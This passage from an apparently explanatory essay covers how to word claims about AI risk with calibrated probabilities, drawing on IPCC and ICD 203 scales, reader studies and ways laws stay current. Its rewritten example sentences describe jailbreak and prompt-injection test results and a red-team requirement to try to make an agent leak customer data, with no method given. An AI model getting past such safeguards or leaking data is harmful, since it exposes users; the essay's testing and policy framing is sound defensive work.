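Neither scale works well for failure rates. The lowest IPCC category covers 0% to 1%, so a brake that fails once in 200 uses and one that fails once in a billion would both be "exceptionally unlikely" to fail. The scales are more useful for saying how likely a claim is to be true. For example, a writer might say that a system "very likely (90–99%)" fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

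Mastrandrea and colleagues rate confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", which are not probabilities. They base the level on the quality of the evidence and on how far the evidence and experts agree. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who knows nothing about a new AI system might say "50%" only because they have no idea. The IPCC guidance is not to use "about as likely as not" in the second case.

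ICD 203 bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers can misunderstand the combination. For example, some readers will take "we have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" as a warning that an attack is coming. A clearer version is "An attack is unlikely (20–45%). We have low confidence in this estimate because it relies on one test." Under ICD 203, analysts should also name developments that would change their judgement, which is similar to the last step of the drafting procedure.

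Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to be only as precise as their evidence allows. If researchers know only that a new defence helps, they should say so without guessing how much. If they know that attacks cost thousands of dollars rather than hundreds, they can give that order of magnitude. If they have enough data for a range, they should give the range instead of a word from the scale. Findings with overwhelming evidence may need no qualification. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to agree too quickly and become overconfident, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussing them.

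Both systems have had problems. *Confident, likely, or both?* describes complaints that IPCC authors applied the guidance inconsistently and that the difference between its scales was unclear. ICD 203 calls for confidence levels without defining "high" or "low". The National Intelligence University lists the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence levels without explaining them. A drafter should therefore explain any confidence level in a few words, such as "because it relies on one test".

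### How readers understand these words

An official scale helps only if readers look at it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They compared each answer with the ICD 203 range. For example, if someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range shares 10 percentage points with the official 5–20%. Together the two ranges span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

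| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap | Best guess inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. A definition at the back of a report will therefore reach few readers, so a number that changes what a sentence means should be in that sentence.

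Larger studies of the IPCC scale found a similar pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Readers everywhere took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range raised the share of answers that matched the official meaning from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from about 19% to 37% for "very likely", but most answers were still outside the official range.

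Part of the problem may be how the IPCC wrote its ranges. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which readers did better when given both ends of a range, such as "66–100%", than when given "more than 66%". Budescu also recommends moving the boundaries to match what people already think the words mean. In samples from Australia and the UK, such a scale matched about 40% of readers' answers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Such scales will still need numbers, because people disagree so much about what the words mean.

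People may also first read a claim about AI in a chatbot's summary. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to convert 11 expressions of likelihood into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally assigned them higher probabilities, with "possible" averaging about 51%, compared with about 37% for people. If the original text gives a number, a reader can at least check the summary against it.

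*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested how people respond to estimates given as numbers rather than words, using 407 national security professionals and members of the public. Decision makers who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. This is the opposite of what the common objection that numbers make a guess look scientific would predict. However, people who produced the estimates became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially those whose estimates were already poor. Numbers therefore help readers more reliably than they help writers, and a drafter should ask someone else to check an estimate before publishing it.

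Sellers have a further reason to prefer words to numbers. In an experiment in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), one person knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and described it to another, who then guessed it. When both benefited from a correct guess, the first person chose words over a number only 14% of the time. That share rose by 25 percentage points when the first person earned more for a guess that was too high or too low. Academics describing research findings to policymakers behaved similarly. When they had an incentive to exaggerate, they led policymakers to estimate effects 22% larger.

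The incentive also made people about 30 percentage points more likely to choose a range over a single number, because a range can favor the person giving it and still be true. A buyer should therefore ask for the counts behind a seller's range, such as how many attacks were tried and how many succeeded.

### Keeping laws up to date

A law can take far longer to correct than a company's website and may stay unchanged for decades, but legislators have several ways to keep its technical parts current.

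A rule can include a review date. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. A review clause makes officials reconsider a rule, but they may leave it unchanged. A sunset clause ends the rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This suits a ban based on a weakness of current systems, though a busy legislature may let a useful rule lapse by accident.

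A law can also refer to a technical standard that experts revise. When US federal agencies write an outside standard into a regulation, they must name a particular edition, and later editions don't count until the agency amends the regulation. This is predictable but can leave companies following an old method. Referring to "the current edition" keeps the regulation up to date but lets a standards committee change the law. The EU compromises by presuming that a company that follows an approved European standard has met the matching duties in the AI Act, and by letting the Commission decide which standards count.

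"State of the art" duties become stricter as good practice improves, but the phrase can mean different things. In a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three levels of duty. The lowest is to follow rules that most practitioners already accept. The middle level, "state of the art", requires the best methods that engineers have developed, even if few companies use them yet. The strictest requires whatever protection is necessary according to the latest science, and the regulator must refuse permission if nobody can build it yet. The AI Act's "generally acknowledged state of the art" seems to fall between the first two, so a company can't be sure whether it must adopt a new defence that only one leading developer uses.

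Legislators can also delegate details that change quickly. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can change this number without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments have time to object. This helps because the computing needed for a given ability tends to fall.

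The last method is to require an outcome and let companies decide how to achieve it. A regulator might require a car to stop for school buses without specifying cameras, maps or any kind of AI. The company then has to show that its design works, usually in an assurance case. Brown and Khlaaf give the example of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients and need such a case for approval in the US. They also say this process would be too demanding for low-stakes AI applications. The process requires regulators with enough expertise to find flaws in a company's argument.

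### Should laws mention particular technologies?

Outcome requirements are a form of technology-neutral law, which applies whatever methods a company uses. Supporters argue that such laws last longer and don't favour one design over another. The US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 shows the risk of naming a specific technology instead. It protects the records of people who rent or buy "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal court ruled that the law covered online streaming by the company Hulu, because of the words "similar audio visual materials". If Congress had mentioned only cassettes, the law would have become almost useless when cassettes became obsolete.

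Critics reply that a neutral law also covers technologies its authors never considered, and may regulate them badly. Legislators have to reconsider a law about a particular technology when that technology changes. Companies also know what such a law requires. "Keep a log of every action the agent takes for six months" is easy to follow and check, while "ensure appropriate accountability" may mean one thing to a company and another to a court five years later. Small companies may have to guess what it means if they can't pay lawyers to work it out, as large companies can.

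A drafter can combine a general requirement in the law with a specific test in guidance. The law could require an AI agent to withstand the attackers it is likely to meet, a requirement that will still make sense in 20 years. Dated guidance could then describe a test for 2027, and the regulator could promise to accept a pass as evidence of compliance for that year. Companies would know what to do, and officials could replace the test without amending the law. However, companies might prepare only for the official test while attackers changed their methods, so the regulator would have to update the test often and keep some of its attacks secret.

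### Five sentences rewritten

The first sentence is "AI systems cannot respond reliably to rare events or deliberate attacks." A version for general-purpose chatbots could say:

> As of December 2026, specialists with a month to invent new attacks are very likely (90–99%) to get at least one prohibited answer from any given general-purpose chatbot. Attacks that work across many requests have become much harder to find for the best-protected models. A high average score does not show how an AI system handles rare situations, so buyers should ask for separate results on those situations.

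The 90–99% figure is a judgement based on the UK AI Security Institute's success against every system it had tested and on the narrow bypass that Amazon researchers found in Claude Fable 5. The second sentence is based on Anthropic's report that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

The first sentence allows for some failed attacks, so one wouldn't refute it. But if two specialist teams each spent a month on a different chatbot and neither got a single prohibited answer, the drafter should withdraw the sentence. If it were true and the results were independent, this would happen at most 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The point about averages is arithmetic, so no new finding could refute it.

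The second sentence is a seller's claim, "Our browser agent is immune to prompt injection." Suppose the product had the test results that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5:

> In tests of the July 2026 version with all safeguards on, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios. For attacks like these, the true success rate is probably below 2.3% (95% confidence). Without the added safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded.

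The seller can still advertise an impressive result, and the buyer learns not to switch off the safeguards. If attackers later succeeded in 50 of 1,000 similar scenarios (5%) against the same version, the 2.3% limit would be wrong. Success with a new kind of attack wouldn't make the statement false, but the seller should add that the tests didn't include that kind of attack.

The third sentence is a requirement, "The system must be secure against attack." A purchasing contract for a customer-service agent could replace it with this:

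> Before release, and after every change to the model or its safeguards, an independent team must spend at least 200 hours trying to make the agent send customer data to an outsider. The team must know how the defences work and may invent new attacks. If an attack succeeds, the supplier must fix the cause and the team must start again. Software outside the model must cap total refunds at $500 a day. Both parties will review these figures every January.

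The 200 hours and the $500 are examples, and a hospital or a bank might choose very different figures. If successful attacks occur at random at a steady rate, 200 hours without one shows with 95% confidence that such a team would need more than about 67 hours on average to succeed (200/3, by the rule of three). The requirement assumes that agents that pass the test will withstand most real attackers. If criminals regularly broke such agents within a few hours, that assumption would be false and the contract would need a different test.

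The fourth sentence is a comparison, "AI drives more safely than people." Waymo's figures support a narrower version:

> Waymo calculated that, up to June 2026, its driverless cars had about 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (85–99%, allowing for chance). The calculation covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with almost no snow.

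An outside recount could refute this claim by finding many serious crashes that Waymo had missed, or by showing that its estimate for human drivers was far too high. New crashes can't refute a claim about the period before June 2026, but they could show that the figure no longer describes the fleet. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about 21 serious crashes in the next 100 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about one. If Waymo's cars had ten, they would still have fewer than human drivers, but "95% fewer" would be far out of date.

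The fifth sentence is "It is mathematically impossible to make AI secure." It could become:

> As of December 2026, we know of no valid proof that every useful chatbot has a jailbreak. Researchers have proved narrower limits. For example, if certain cryptographic puzzles are as hard as they seem, some chatbots can't be protected by any filter that runs much faster than the chatbot and still accepts innocent prompts.

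A proof that covered every possible design and defined "useful" sensibly would make the first part false. A fast way to solve the puzzles would remove the support for the example. Dates are worth including even in claims about mathematics, because such claims may depend on what researchers have proved so far.

### Are qualified sentences too long or too weak?

The new version of the first sentence is nearly six times as long as the original. A minister can't use it in a speech, and an official with 20 such paragraphs to read may skip them all. Qualified sentences can also sound like advice to do nothing.

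Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words such as "unlikely" convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the opposite. Wintle and colleagues describe research in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose success was "quite uncertain", although other readers gave the two phrases the same probability. A writer who replaces such words with numbers may therefore remove a recommendation without noticing, and should restate it in a separate sentence.

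Friedman and colleagues' results suggest another drawback of using numbers. If numbers make officials more willing to gather information, they may also delay urgent decisions. In an emergency, a drafter should put the instruction before the estimate.

A short version can support a firm rule. Suppose a benefits office wants to let a chatbot deal with claimants:

> As of December 2026, skilled attackers can still get past chatbots' safeguards. Our chatbot must therefore be unable to change a claimant's bank details. A staff member must make every change, after phoning the claimant on the number already on file.

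The first sentence has 11 words, the same number as "AI systems cannot respond reliably to rare events or deliberate attacks". It leaves out the attackers' resources, the measure and the evidence, so the office couldn't use it to choose between two chatbots. It also doesn't cover rare events. But the rule doesn't depend on those details, because an attacker with one working method could redirect payments from thousands of claimants. The office would want the same protection whether the method took ten minutes or a week to find.

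If chatbots became much harder to attack, the office would have to rewrite the first sentence, but it might well keep the rule. Many employers already require a second check before anyone, even trusted staff, changes bank details.
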